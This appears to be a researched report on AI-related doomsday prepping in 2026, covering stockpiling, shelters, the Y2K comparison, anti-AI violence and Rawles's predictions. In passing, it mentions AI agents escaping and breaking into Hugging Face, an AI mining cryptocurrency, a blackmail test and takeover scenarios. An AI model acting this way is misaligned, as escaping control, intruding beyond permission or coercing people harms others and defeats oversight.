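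These answers were reasonable replies to the blackout rumor but poor advice about preparing for emergencies. FEMA lists assembling supplies as a basic step for every household. Vance put a bunker and a stock of food and water in the same answer, which discouraged the cheap precaution along with the extravagant one. He also said that "you have to be prepared for everything", which did not clarify his meaning.

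Christensen replied to him in a video, "Yes, we should be preparing." She told Lotz that each prepared person is one less to worry about in a crisis. But she strongly discouraged panic buying and told her viewers to buy only what their household needs and eats, which is close to the British checklist's advice.

Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA under President Biden and had since left office, thought it natural that people were shaken by so many failures close together. She advised them to find out which disasters happen where they live and prepare for those. People who are unlikely to lose access to supplies for long don't always need weeks of food, she said. Monique Imroth, who lives in San Diego County, already prepares for local disasters. Wildfires have forced her and her wife to leave home quickly, so they stay ready to go. She told NPR that prepping was for "whatever weird thing happens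 on Tuesday", such as one of them losing a job.

Many of the preppers and officials therefore agreed on what supplies an ordinary family should keep at home, but disagreed about whether the autumn's news was a reason to hurry.

### How much of it was about AI

The timing of events is the best clue to what set off the buying. Survival Frog's 21 days of high sales began on 27 October, two days after the report on the Pentagon's plan and one day after Bongino's broadcast. Microsoft's services failed 16 days later, on 12 November, and Christensen had already filmed the half-empty Costco by then. The outages increased the buying and drew television coverage, but they can't have started it.

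Byron Walker credited the Pentagon's plan and the official advice from Britain and the European Union, not AI. He is guessing about his customers' motives, but his guess fits the dates.

War seems to have been the main hazard in people's minds. The Pentagon's plan is about war, Lahbib spoke of war, and the United States had been fighting Iran, whose closure of the Strait of Hormuz had already raised fuel prices. Even Adams, who had told his readers in July that machines were going to exterminate them, left artificial intelligence out of his article's keywords when the year's biggest opportunity to sell them preparedness came. The 20 keywords included "cyberattack", "grid collapse", "debt collapse" and "World War III". St. Clair advised people not to dwell on the cause of the crisis.

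The midterm elections of 3 November probably mattered less. Michael Mills told Walker that uncertainty flares up around elections, when everything can seem to be at stake. But the rush was still going two weeks after the vote, and it should have eased by then if the elections had been the main cause. Mills had also noticed that some preppers relaxed after Trump won in 2016. This time Trump was in office, and many of the loudest calls to stock up came from his own side.

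AI did contribute, mostly by making a huge cyberattack seem likely. Since September, the public had heard AI researchers talk about extinction, Dario Amodei forecast a botnet and Stuhlmüller recommend two weeks of supplies. Hackers had also heated the freezers of French supermarkets. Lotz lists fear of AI-led cyberattacks first among the reasons for the new interest. A person who had followed this news would have found it easier to believe that a single attacker was taking down Microsoft, the airports and the banks. But without the late October news about bases and governments, the same person might never have gone to Costco to stock up.

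By the end of November, AI had become a bigger part of the conversation, at least among professionals. Madhavapeddy wrote that his friends were asking him how to stay safe in "an AI-driven societal meltdown". He cited a New York Times columnist who had planned how his family would get through a week in Brooklyn with the country's infrastructure offline, and another writer who wondered on his blog whether he had become an AI prepper. Madhavapeddy's own advice assumed that the power would stay on, and he suggested that people move their email to a provider they trust and take back control over what they read.

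## Would preparing help?

Whether preparing is worthwhile depends on what happens. Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, argues that preparing is useless if AI kills everyone and unnecessary if life goes on much as before. He thinks it can only be worthwhile in what he calls the "messy middle", where things go badly wrong but a household's precautions still make a difference. His examples include an AI-assisted pandemic, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, riots, and a rogue AI that causes havoc online before people contain it.

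Norman wrote the post for the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. He isn't a prepper and calls heavy prepping "more like an aesthetic than a calculated choice".

### Preparing as a sum

His argument amounts to a short formula. For each thing that might happen, multiply its probability (p) by the difference that preparing would make if it did happen (d). Then add up the results and subtract the cost:

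value of preparing = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + … − cost

One way to measure d is by how much a family would be willing to pay, once the disaster had come, to have been prepared. The table does this for an imaginary family over ten years. All the probabilities and dollar amounts are invented. The year's food includes the two-week kit, and the retreat includes both.

| What happens | Chance | Two-week kit | Year's food | Rural retreat |
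|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of up to two weeks | 30% | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Blackout of several months | 0.5% | $20,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Pandemic much worse than Covid-19 | 2% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Lasting loss of the main income | 10% | $300 | $4,000 | −$50,000 |
| Tyranny | 2% | $0 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| AI kills everyone | 3% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| None of these | 52.5% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
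| **Sum of p × d** | | **$680** | **$3,950** | **$3,450** |
| **Cost** | | **$300** | **$8,000** | **$100,000** |

The kit is worth buying, mainly because short outages are common. The year's food costs about twice what it is worth to this family, and the retreat costs far more than it is worth.

If the family eats half of the food before it spoils, its real cost drops to $4,000 and the purchase almost breaks even. Even at full price, the food is worth buying if the chance of a months-long blackout is above about 1.5 percent. For the retreat, that chance would have to be about 10 percent. Preppers and everyone else therefore disagree about large purchases mostly because they differ on how likely a very long blackout is.

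The chance of extinction has little effect on whether preparing is worthwhile. Raising it from 3 to 30 percent, and lowering the "none of these" row by the same amount, changes none of the totals. If Mike Adams's 99.9 percent applied to everyone, preparing would be pointless, because the other rows would share the remaining 0.1 percent and the $300 kit would be worth about 70 cents. Adams avoids this conclusion only because he expects off-grid homesteaders to survive.

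### Each prediction in turn

Food rarely saves lives in a short outage. Most of the Texans who died in the 2021 storm died of cold, and some people poisoned themselves with carbon monoxide by running generators or grills indoors. Warm bedding, water, medicine and a carbon monoxide alarm would have helped them more than extra food. *Do you want a first-principled preparedness guide*, a post by Ulrik Horn, the founder of the shelter company Fønix, makes a similar point about Hurricane Katrina, where drowning and injuries were the main causes of death. Horn also doubts that a bunker reduces a person's risk of dying by much.

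Water is the hardest thing to store for a long blackout. A family of four that drinks and cooks with a gallon each per day needs 1,460 gallons a year, which weighs about six tons. City pumps run on backup generators for a while and then stop. Horn thinks a private supply of clean water would probably protect people better than a private supply of power, and this is the best argument for the spring-fed farm that Rawles recommends. But the farm would be a long way from a hospital, and lack of medical care caused many of the deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. The farm would also be much less secure once hungry neighbors knew about it.

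If the family loses its main income to AI, its stored food saves it a year of grocery bills. The retreat probably hurts, because it has fewer employers nearby and a remote property can be slow to sell. A family that owns a cheap rural house outright would have low expenses, so it would be better off than the table suggests. Savings and a skill that employers still want would help most families more. Prepper Life rates nursing, the trades and farming as the work least exposed to AI.

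Household supplies would help least if the prediction of tyranny came true. In 1932 and 1933, Soviet officials searched Ukrainian farms and took grain and other food. Millions of people starved, most of them country people who knew how to grow and store food. Stored food might help a family get through a spell without a bank card or a ration permit, but a government that wants the food can take it. Savings abroad and a valid passport would be more useful to someone who needed to leave. Laws that limit surveillance protect people who can't leave, but they have to be in place before a tyrant takes over.

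Predictions of an AI takeover cover several outcomes, and preparing would help in only some of them. If the AI kills everyone, preparing makes no difference. If it rules over people, as in Rawles's scenario, an off-grid farmer would be harder to blackmail or cut off, though satellites and drones could still find him. If people contain the AI after a few bad weeks, a family needs the same things as in any cyberattack.

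How much preparing would help depends on how likely AI is to cause a disaster that is serious but survivable, and people who worry about AI disagree about that. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI seeking power wouldn't need to kill most people, only to destroy or control their institutions. War, unrest and broken supply chains would then be more likely than extinction, and it would make sense to learn to live without electricity. A reader replied that advanced AI will probably either not be very dangerous or be lethal whatever people do. If it brought civilization down slowly, he added, people would have plenty of time to prepare later. He may be right about a slow decline, but frightened people can quickly buy up generators and emergency radios, as they did in the autumn of 2026.

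### Rawles's advice and the alternatives

Rawles tells readers to leave the cities, go off-grid and distrust anything that connects to the internet. Mainstream lists are written for people who will stay where they live. Vox's *How to prepare for a huge disaster* (2026) is a guide for people in tiny apartments, with the promise "No bunker required". Torres's *Practical Preparedness Checklist* (2026), written for an AI course for older students at a California university, describes the right amount of supplies as "Buffer, Not Hoarding". The table compares Rawles's advice with these lists and with what a slow economic shock would require.

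| | Rawles | Mainstream kit | Slow economic shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to live | A farm with spring water, far from cities | The family's present home | Near several possible employers |
| Food and water | Long-term storage food and a way to grow more | Three days to two weeks, with a gallon of water per person per day | Enough to cut the grocery bill |
| Money | Precious metals and goods to barter | Small bills | An emergency fund and little debt |
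| Internet | As few connected devices as possible | Unique passwords, automatic updates and backups | A connection for job hunting and training |
| Skills | Traditional self-sufficiency | Spotting a cloned voice or a fake message | One new skill that pays |

Rawles and the mainstream lists conflict most directly over the internet. He warns that any connected vehicle or appliance puts its owner at risk, and the French freezers show what can happen to old, neglected equipment. But Norman recommends turning on automatic updates because they repair known flaws, and an offline device can't receive them. An old laptop kept offline for months and then connected in an emergency would be especially vulnerable. The sensible compromise is to disconnect things that don't need the internet, such as a refrigerator, and keep everything else up to date.

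Norman and Prepper Life both recommend a way to check that a caller is really a relative, such as a family code word. This costs nothing and protects against a crime that already happens. Precious metals would help in far fewer situations. They might hold their value if money failed, but a supermarket that couldn't take cards would be more likely to accept a five-dollar bill than a silver coin.

Moving to the country has drawbacks even if nothing goes wrong. About a fifth of Americans live in rural areas, but about two-fifths of road deaths happen there. A family that moves to avoid a rare disaster may drive much more and so raise its risk of a car crash, which is more common. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that religious people who expected Judgment Day to come soon often made poor decisions because of it, even given their own beliefs. His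 central advice, that "Normal Life is Worth Living", is worth following for people who aren't sure of their forecast, because the years in which nothing terrible happens matter too.

### Engineered pandemics and filtered air

A private shelter could help most in a pandemic, because the disease spreads through breath and a household can reduce its contact with other people. Governments and AI companies worry that AI could help someone cause a pandemic deliberately.

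Making a biological weapon has generally required knowledge, materials and practical skill. AI mainly helps with knowledge. It can explain difficult science to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed, which used to require an experienced colleague. It can't supply the materials, and reading about laboratory work doesn't make someone good at it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the danger was real. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 noted that several developers had taken such precautions in 2025 and said it was still hard to tell how much practical obstacles hinder attackers.

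Both companies were saying that they couldn't prove a model safe, which is a weaker claim than saying it is dangerous. The best direct test is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, in which the research group Active Site gave 153 beginners a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI, while others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, so AI gave no measurable advantage overall. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The trial used mid-2025 models, and much more capable ones have come out since.

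In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked specialists how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The typical answer was 0.3 percent a year. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, a level that tests suggested AI had already reached. A yearly risk of 1.5 percent comes to about 14 percent over ten years. But the specialists thought the yearly risk would fall back to 0.4 percent if AI companies guarded their models well and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove most of the added risk for everyone.

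*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, such as propaganda and attacks by lone individuals, rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism.

In a filtered shelter, a fan pushes air in through filters that catch nearly all airborne particles, and the slightly higher pressure inside makes air leak out through any gaps instead of in. A Chinese translation of Rob Price's article on the website Huxiu describes the cheap version built by the AI researcher called Henry. He planned to use a pressurized tent of the kind used for growing plants, stack several high-grade filters in front of the air intake, and fill the tent with supplies. He expected to pay less than $10,000, including the three years of food. He later decided to buy land in California for something more permanent. Horn's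 ready-made shelter costs about four times as much as the tent.

| | Approximate cost | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirator with filters | £20 to £40 | Let one person go out to work or shop | Needs a good seal, so a beard can defeat it |
| Two months of food at home | A few hundred dollars per person | Let a family avoid shops during the worst wave | Someone may still have to go to work |
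| Henry's tent | Under $10,000 | Keep the air clean for a family that stays inside | Needs constant power |
| Fønix shelter | $39,000 | The same, ready-made | Needs constant power |

Most of the benefit comes from the measures in the first two rows. A family that stays alone in a detached house, with enough food, already shares no air with infected people. A shelter adds much more in an apartment block. In 2003 the SARS virus infected more than 300 residents of one Hong Kong housing estate, where faulty plumbing and air currents probably carried it between apartments. A shelter would also help against a germ that survives for a long time outdoors, though most viruses that spread between people don't.

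Horn fears germs of that kind. Holistic News reports that he expects AI to be able to create mirror life within five to ten years. The 38 scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in *Science* in December 2024 thought that making them was probably at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to try. They feared that the bacteria could infect people, animals and crops and persist in the environment. If the danger never went away, three years of food would not be enough, although it might keep a family alive while others looked for a treatment.

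The shelter also depends on people outside it. A 50-watt fan uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day, slightly more than the capacity of the smaller battery that Andreas Stuhlmüller recommends. If a disease were so deadly that power workers stopped coming to work, the electricity would fail and the shelter would need solar panels or a lot of fuel. The family inside therefore has a strong interest in protecting those workers. The price of one Fønix shelter would buy $50 respirators for 780 of them.

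### Objections and replies

Many people who fear AI object that preparing takes effort away from prevention. Norman suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on precautions and then going back to helping prevent a disaster. Maharaj's *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* proposes joint measures by communities and institutions, including safe zones, quarantine protocols and ways to communicate without relying on AI.

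The objection is strong against a retreat, which can use up a family's savings and years of its time, but weak against a box of supplies. Self-interest still favors the retreat, because its owner gets all the benefit, whereas everybody shares the benefit of a safer AI industry. The same LessWrong post offers a reply. Its writer found that people didn't take his fears seriously because he didn't act as if he believed them, and he thought becoming a prepper would be an honest signal that he did. But he also recognized that many people regard preppers as conspiracy theorists and might take his warning even less seriously.

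The reader who replied to him said that, in principle, the best way to prepare would be to invest in AI companies, get rich, and buy supplies just before the disaster. But the reader refused to invest because doing so would help cause the disaster.

Preparing is also easier for the rich. According to Harrison Dupré, Peter Thiel had a New Zealand passport and a large property there by 2017. A family living paycheck to paycheck can't easily buy two weeks of extra food, and renters may have nowhere to store it. This inequality is a reason for governments to hold stocks for people who can't afford their own.

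Shortages are a more immediate worry. PJ Media's *33 Countries Are Telling Their Citizens to Stockpile Supplies As Threats Multiply* (2026) estimates that stores and warehouses hold between a few days and a couple of weeks of food at normal demand, and warns that people don't buy normally in a crisis. The effect of stockpiling on supply depends mostly on timing. Demand would triple if every household bought two extra weeks of food in the same week, but it would rise by only about 4 percent if they spread those purchases over a year, and shops would order more. Masks ran so short in early 2020 that the US surgeon general asked the public to stop buying them. People who buy respirators before an epidemic leave more for nurses when it starts.

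This supports the preppers' favorite reply, that a household with supplies doesn't need rescuing and leaves more help for others. Krystal Christensen makes this argument, and Rawles adds that stored food lets a family feed other people. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to people who stay and share. A doctor or an electrician who leaves for a hidden farm may not need help, but is no longer there to provide it.

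### From preparing to resisting

In an August 2026 post on SurvivalBlog, Rawles goes beyond survival advice, telling readers to be ready both to "lay low" and to "push back" against an AI takeover by using guerrilla tactics and staying anonymous. He says he has criticized AI too publicly to hide and will probably be a target himself. He names no target for attack and describes a response to a takeover, not a campaign against companies now. The most concrete role he offers is for people too old or ill to fight, who would use their stores and precious metals to supply others.

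Rawles calls the method "leaderless resistance". Louis Beam, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, popularized that phrase on the American far right in the 1980s and 1990s for violence by individuals and tiny groups who take no orders. Rawles doesn't mention Beam, and the phrase has spread well beyond the far right. Because the method has no leader, nobody can call off a mistake. Each reader would decide alone whether the takeover had begun, and Rawles has told readers to disbelieve reassuring news. A reader who also shared his belief that many AI billionaires are demon-possessed could conclude that the time to fight had already come, although Rawles doesn't say so.

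People angry about data centers have already targeted others who weren't building them. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* reports that officials in a Michigan township received messages saying they should be dismembered, although the township had no data center in development and had a moratorium on building one. In California, callers abused a builder whose crew was working on houses.

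Violence against people connected with AI is rare, but it has happened. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note opposing data centers. Police had made no arrest by September. Four days after the shooting, according to prosecutors, Daniel Moreno-Gama threw the firebomb at Sam Altman's house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian magazine report on another CSIS study, says he carried a document calling for the killing of AI executives and has pleaded not guilty. Neither attack killed anyone, and CSIS found no link between them and no organized campaign.

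In June police broke up a plot to attack a cage-fighting event at the White House with drones and rifles. Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a reprinted Newsweek article, reports that five people face charges. The mother of a 19-year-old suspect had told police that he was stockpiling weapons and had joined an online group whose many complaints included data centers using up water. Abrams's *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026) cites a court document that calls the group "ultra-religious and anti-government". Raw Story's *The most elaborate Trump assassination plot yet bucked his own script* (2026) found that the defendants' mix of beliefs fitted no usual category.

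The closest any of these reports comes to a link with preppers is the stockpiling of rifles for an attack, which is not prepping. None of them describes a suspect as a prepper or a reader of survivalist writing. The Indianapolis attacker is unknown, so nobody can rule out that he is a prepper. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) attributes anti-technology violence in Europe and the Americas to anarchist cells, environmental extremists of the far right and other kinds, and individuals acting alone, and doesn't mention preppers.

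Threats are much more common than attacks. CNN reviewed more than 100 police reports about data centers and found dozens of threats, including notes claiming that there were bombs at building sites, but very few led to violence, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that protesters had wrecked a laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centers. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a strong association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association doesn't show that the fear causes the support, and supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it.

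Police sometimes blur that distinction. For *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a document showing that officers scan social media for posts opposing data centers, including lawful ones. Lubrano warns that treating peaceful critics as extremists can drive some of them toward extremism. Police should be equally cautious with preppers, since storing food is not evidence of a plot.

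Sabotage would also hurt the people preppers say they want to protect. In January 2026 an attack on power cables in Berlin left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without electricity. An anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility and said it was striking at the fossil fuel industry and the data centers AI depends on.

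## Why people expect collapse, and what happens when it does not come

The 39 preppers whom Mills visited in 2014 had food for weeks or months, but they didn't think any one disaster was especially likely. Bradley, in northern California, contrasted himself with the people on *Doomsday Preppers*, who each seemed to be waiting for one particular catastrophe. Predictions that AI will take over within a few years are much more definite than a general feeling that something may go wrong, and because they set a time limit, events can prove them wrong.

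### Why people prepare

Government warnings, as well as the news, added to the unease of Mills's interviewees. Joshua became more interested in prepping when he learned that FEMA recommended keeping two weeks of water. Ray thought an economic collapse was possible because the president and Congress had warned in 2008 that the financial system might fail, and he considered them credible. The buying in autumn 2026 also followed official announcements. Mills left open why some Americans prep while neighbors who watch the same news don't, and why prepping thrives in the United States more than anywhere else.

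*Preparing for a World without Markets*, by Campbell, Sinclair and Browne, describes the full study behind the 2019 article on European preppers. The researchers analyzed more than 1,000 threads on three online forums. Between August and October 2017, one of them also took part openly in the largest forum, writing about 180 posts. They then interviewed seven experienced preppers, including a lawyer and a former merchant navy officer. Forum members discussed farming, lock-picking, mental health and how to light a fire, but they seldom said which disaster would require these skills. The risks they did name ranged from a car breakdown to the complete collapse of the banks. According to Sinclair and colleagues, preppers often said their interest began at a turning point in their lives, such as an illness, the loss of a job or an inside view of a financial crisis.

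The first two interviewees suggested the other five, so the seven may be unusually like-minded. The researchers gave two of the three forums pseudonyms containing "UK", so the "European" preppers were probably mostly British. Forum members also resented how journalists had portrayed preppers, which gave them a reason to sound sensible.

In *On Post-apocalyptic and Doomsday Prepping Beliefs*, Fetterman and colleagues (2019) developed a scale of 12 statements about how people would behave after a collapse and whether it is necessary to prepare. They used it in seven studies with 1,034 people, two of which compared real preppers with other people. High scorers tended to be less agreeable, less humble, more cynical, more conservative and more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Some of this follows from the questions, since a cynical person will readily agree that survivors would fight over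 resources. Belief in the need to prepare was also associated with bad experiences in daily life and with global political events.

In *Doomsday Prepping During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Smith and Thomas (2021) gave the same scale to 384 people, average age 24, recruited on social media and among psychology students. Prepping beliefs were stronger in people with more anxiety and in people who found uncertainty hard to bear, even when a bad outcome was unlikely. How close the virus was to them made no significant difference, but seeing other people panic-buy did. When Smith and Thomas considered the factors together, only older age, being male, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and traditional masculinity still made a separate difference. These young volunteers, surveyed during a pandemic, may differ a good deal from people who have been prepping for many years.

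The political theorists Robert Kirsch and Emily Ray take up Mills's question about why prepping is so American. Arizona State University's *How America Became a Prepping Society* (2026) summarizes their 2024 book *Be Prepared*, which traces prepping from the Boy Scouts through Cold War shelters to Silicon Valley's plans for space colonies. They call the result "bunkerization", a society in which people give up on solving problems together and each household buys its own protection. In *The World in a Bunker*, an interview for CAPAS, a research center on apocalypse in Heidelberg, Kirsch said that many preppers think they can "win" a catastrophe by making wise purchases. Ray added that the future they imagine usually looks like an idealized past, with a small farm and a traditional family. As a work of history and theory, the book can explain why the idea comes easily to Americans, but not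 why one neighbor takes it up and another doesn't.

mudac's *The prepper movement*, from a design museum in Lausanne, still describes preppers as convinced that collapse is inevitable. Few of the people Mills and Campbell studied fit that description. Specific events seem to matter most for when people buy. My Patriot Supply, a survival retailer, told the technology site Motherboard that Ebola had caused a huge rise in sales and that sales had almost tripled in the few weeks before the 2016 election. Preppers for whom AI is one worry among many would still have reasons to keep the food if they stopped worrying about it.

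### How many people think the end is near

Belief in the end of the world is much more common than prepping. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans, and about a third agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people to compare them, so the sample may not match the country as a whole. Matthew Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by the "end" some people meant human extinction, while others meant a collapse of civilization or a transformation that might lead to a utopia.

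Each participant answered questions about one of five kinds of risk, chosen at random. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end was close saw their assigned risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget. People who expected God to bring about the end were less willing to support such measures. About 280 people would have answered questions about technological risk, and AI was only one example in that category, which also included disinformation, so the study provides little evidence about AI in particular.

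Polls that ask directly about AI get alarming answers, but people don't seem to act on them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not.

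Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. When YouGov asked Americans about the end of the human race in general terms, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Concern was higher about several specific causes, including AI, an inconsistency that also appeared in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. In an October 2025 survey, 61 percent of adults thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that a majority in the same survey expected AI to destroy humanity. A person could hold both views, for example by expecting an AI less intelligent than humans to start a nuclear war, but many respondents had probably not considered whether their answers were consistent.

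People's financial decisions are better evidence of their beliefs than their answers to polls. An Ipsos poll in May 2012 found that 8 percent of people worldwide thought the world would end on the Maya calendar date that December. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), an essay on a philosophy blog, points out that few of them seem to have taken out large loans, even though they would not have expected to repay them.

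Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, the economist Ned Augenblick and his colleagues offered some of Camping's followers a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. Nearly all of them took the $5. A group of Seventh-day Adventists, who expect the Second Coming but had set no date, were willing to wait for a modest increase.

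If we judge belief by people's actions, a prepper who sells a house and moves to a remote farm because of AI clearly believes in the danger, while someone who tells a pollster that AI will probably kill everyone may rarely think about it.

### Selling supplies beside the warning

Some people who warn about collapse also earn their living from doing so. A video summary on Brighteon, Mike Adams's video site, presents AI as humanity's greatest existential threat and recommends stockpiling supplies and securing clean water. Links below the summary lead to his Health Ranger Store, a page of special offers and a newsletter.

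James Wesley Rawles lists recommended retreat areas for free on SurvivalBlog and refers readers who want more detail to a book he wrote with his son. He also predicts that the blog may one day disappear or that an AI will replace it with a fake. He writes that readers could then trust only his archive on USB sticks and his printed newsletter. If he is right, these are sensible products, but his warning also gives readers a reason to buy them that no competing source of information can remove.

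The trade is much larger than these two men. US preppers spent $11 billion on gear in 2023, according to a Finder.com survey cited by The Week. That total depends on who counts as a prepper, and probably includes many families who bought little more than batteries and bottled water. In Jasper Craven's *How 4Patriots and My Patriot Supply Cashed In on Prepping*, a magazine article about two big retailers, Kirsch and Ray describe the industry's pitch as "purchase your way to safety". Craven also shows that prepping has roots outside commerce. The Mormon leader Ezra Taft Benson, who had seen hunger in Europe after the Second World War, urged church members not to grow complacent.

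People who make money from prepping aren't necessarily lying about it. Daisy Luther, who founded the website The Organic Prepper, lost the father of her children in late 2010. According to the magazine Shoe Leather, she quit her job, cashed in her severance pay and retirement savings, and moved her family to a series of remote homes in Canada and California, where she learned homesteading. She had risked her own money on self-reliance before she made prepping her living.

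Money affects which warnings people hear more than whether a particular warning is true. A site that depends on sales of emergency food gains nothing by reporting that a danger has passed. The Organic Prepper placed an invitation to its newsletter and a free guide to home canning between the paragraphs of a column claiming that recent events had vindicated preppers. Sellers also tend to recommend things a household can buy rather than laws or a better-defended power grid, which earn them no commission. The claim that the danger is close and supplies are running out deserves the most skepticism because it sells the most. Readers can check a statement about what an AI did in a test without knowing what the writer sells.

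### The year 2000

Before AI, people expected another computer problem, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, to end civilization. From the 1960s, programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. A program that calculated a pension or checked an expiry date could then give wrong results or stop working.

Some forecasts went far beyond billing errors. Gary North, a historian and Christian writer, predicted on his website that banks, railroads and power grids would fail together and that society would break down. Edward Yourdon, a well-known software expert, and his daughter Jennifer wrote *Time Bomb 2000*, a household guide covering outages lasting from a few days to ten years. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent. American officials advised people to prepare as they would for a winter storm.

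Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more worldwide on repairs, about a third of it in the United States. Programmers rewrote dates with four-digit years or used a shortcut called windowing, in which a program might treat the years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. They tested the repairs by setting the clocks on spare computers forward.

No country lost its power grid or its banks to the Y2K computer bug when the year 2000 began. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites stopped working properly, and slot machines failed at racetracks in Delaware. The worst known harm came to light months later. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so 154 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Four of them were carrying affected babies.

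People still argue about why so little went wrong when the year 2000 began. The Australian economist John Quiggin noted that countries such as Italy and South Korea started repairs late and spent much less, yet had no more trouble than the big spenders. Many small businesses that did nothing were fine too. Defenders of the repairs, such as the British software engineer Martyn Thomas, reply that engineers found and fixed thousands of real faults. Late starters also used standard software that suppliers had already corrected. Unrepaired systems had failed before 2000. At a grocery store in Michigan, the cash registers kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired that year.

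Both explanations seem to be partly right, for different systems. Banks and pension offices used dates in almost everything they did, and would have had serious trouble without the repairs. Most of the equipment that runs power stations and water pumps turned out not to depend on the year, so North's chain of failures would probably have stopped there even without repairs. The forecasts of collapse rested on untested assumptions about how far the failures would spread.

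AI is harder to prepare for than Y2K in one respect. In 1999 engineers knew the date and the fault, so they could set clocks forward and test what would happen. Nobody can run a similar test to see what a more capable AI will do. Scott Gardner wrote in a humorous column for language teachers that the latest doomsday is also "more difficult to pinpoint on a calendar".

### Scoring Rawles's dates

Rawles has published enough dated predictions to check. His main list, in an undated post on SurvivalBlog, runs from 2026 to 2033. He probably wrote it in the 2025–26 academic year, because the newest event he mentions is from July 2025 and he says his son is in the third year of a degree that ends in 2027. The table combines that list with his warning of spring 2026.

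| What Rawles predicted | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes the main driver of Western economic growth | 2026 | Partly right for the United States, unproven elsewhere |
| AI writes nearly 90 percent of blogs (an estimate he passed on) | End of 2026 | No reliable count exists |
| An AI goes "fully rogue" and spreads around the world | Perhaps within months of spring 2026 | Agents got out in July, but no copy of a model is known to have spread |
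| Last chance to move to the country | Perhaps spring and summer 2026 | Wrong so far, since people can still move |
| AI transforms at least a dozen industries | 2027 | Too vague to score |
| Media, government agencies and parties use AI extensively | 2028 | Already largely true when he wrote |
| AI's demand for power strains the grid | 2029 | Already beginning when he wrote |
| Rival AIs fight cyberwars between multinational companies | 2030 | Not yet |
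| The first AI becomes self-aware and openly acts in its own interest | 2032 | No agreed test for self-awareness |
| An economic tipping point, and a division into pro-AI and anti-AI camps | 2033 | Too vague to score |

The growth forecast is the best of those due this year. In March, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) called AI spending an engine of American growth and reported that four companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion. AI spending isn't necessarily the main source of growth, though, and consumer spending also contributed in the third quarter. The article also describes a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier. This looks like movement toward the anti-AI camp Rawles expects, but he doesn't specify how divided people would have to be.

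His forecast of cyberwars between companies looks less strange now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, although neither company was attacking the other.

The most important prediction is the arrival of the first self-aware AI. Rawles put it in 2032, but by spring 2026 he feared that such a system would escape within months, about six years sooner. It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, and some of it had, since the Alibaba system that began mining cryptocurrency doesn't appear in the earlier post. But the blackmail test he listed among "recent revelations" dates from May 2025, before the newest events in the earlier post, so it can't explain why he moved the date.

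Words such as "perhaps" and "may" make it hard to judge whether the spring warning was wrong. If Rawles meant a 10 percent chance, he should have expected a quiet summer, but if he meant 70 percent, the quiet summer counts heavily against him. He also wrote that a takeover attempt "may occur in less than a year", a period that ends in spring 2027.

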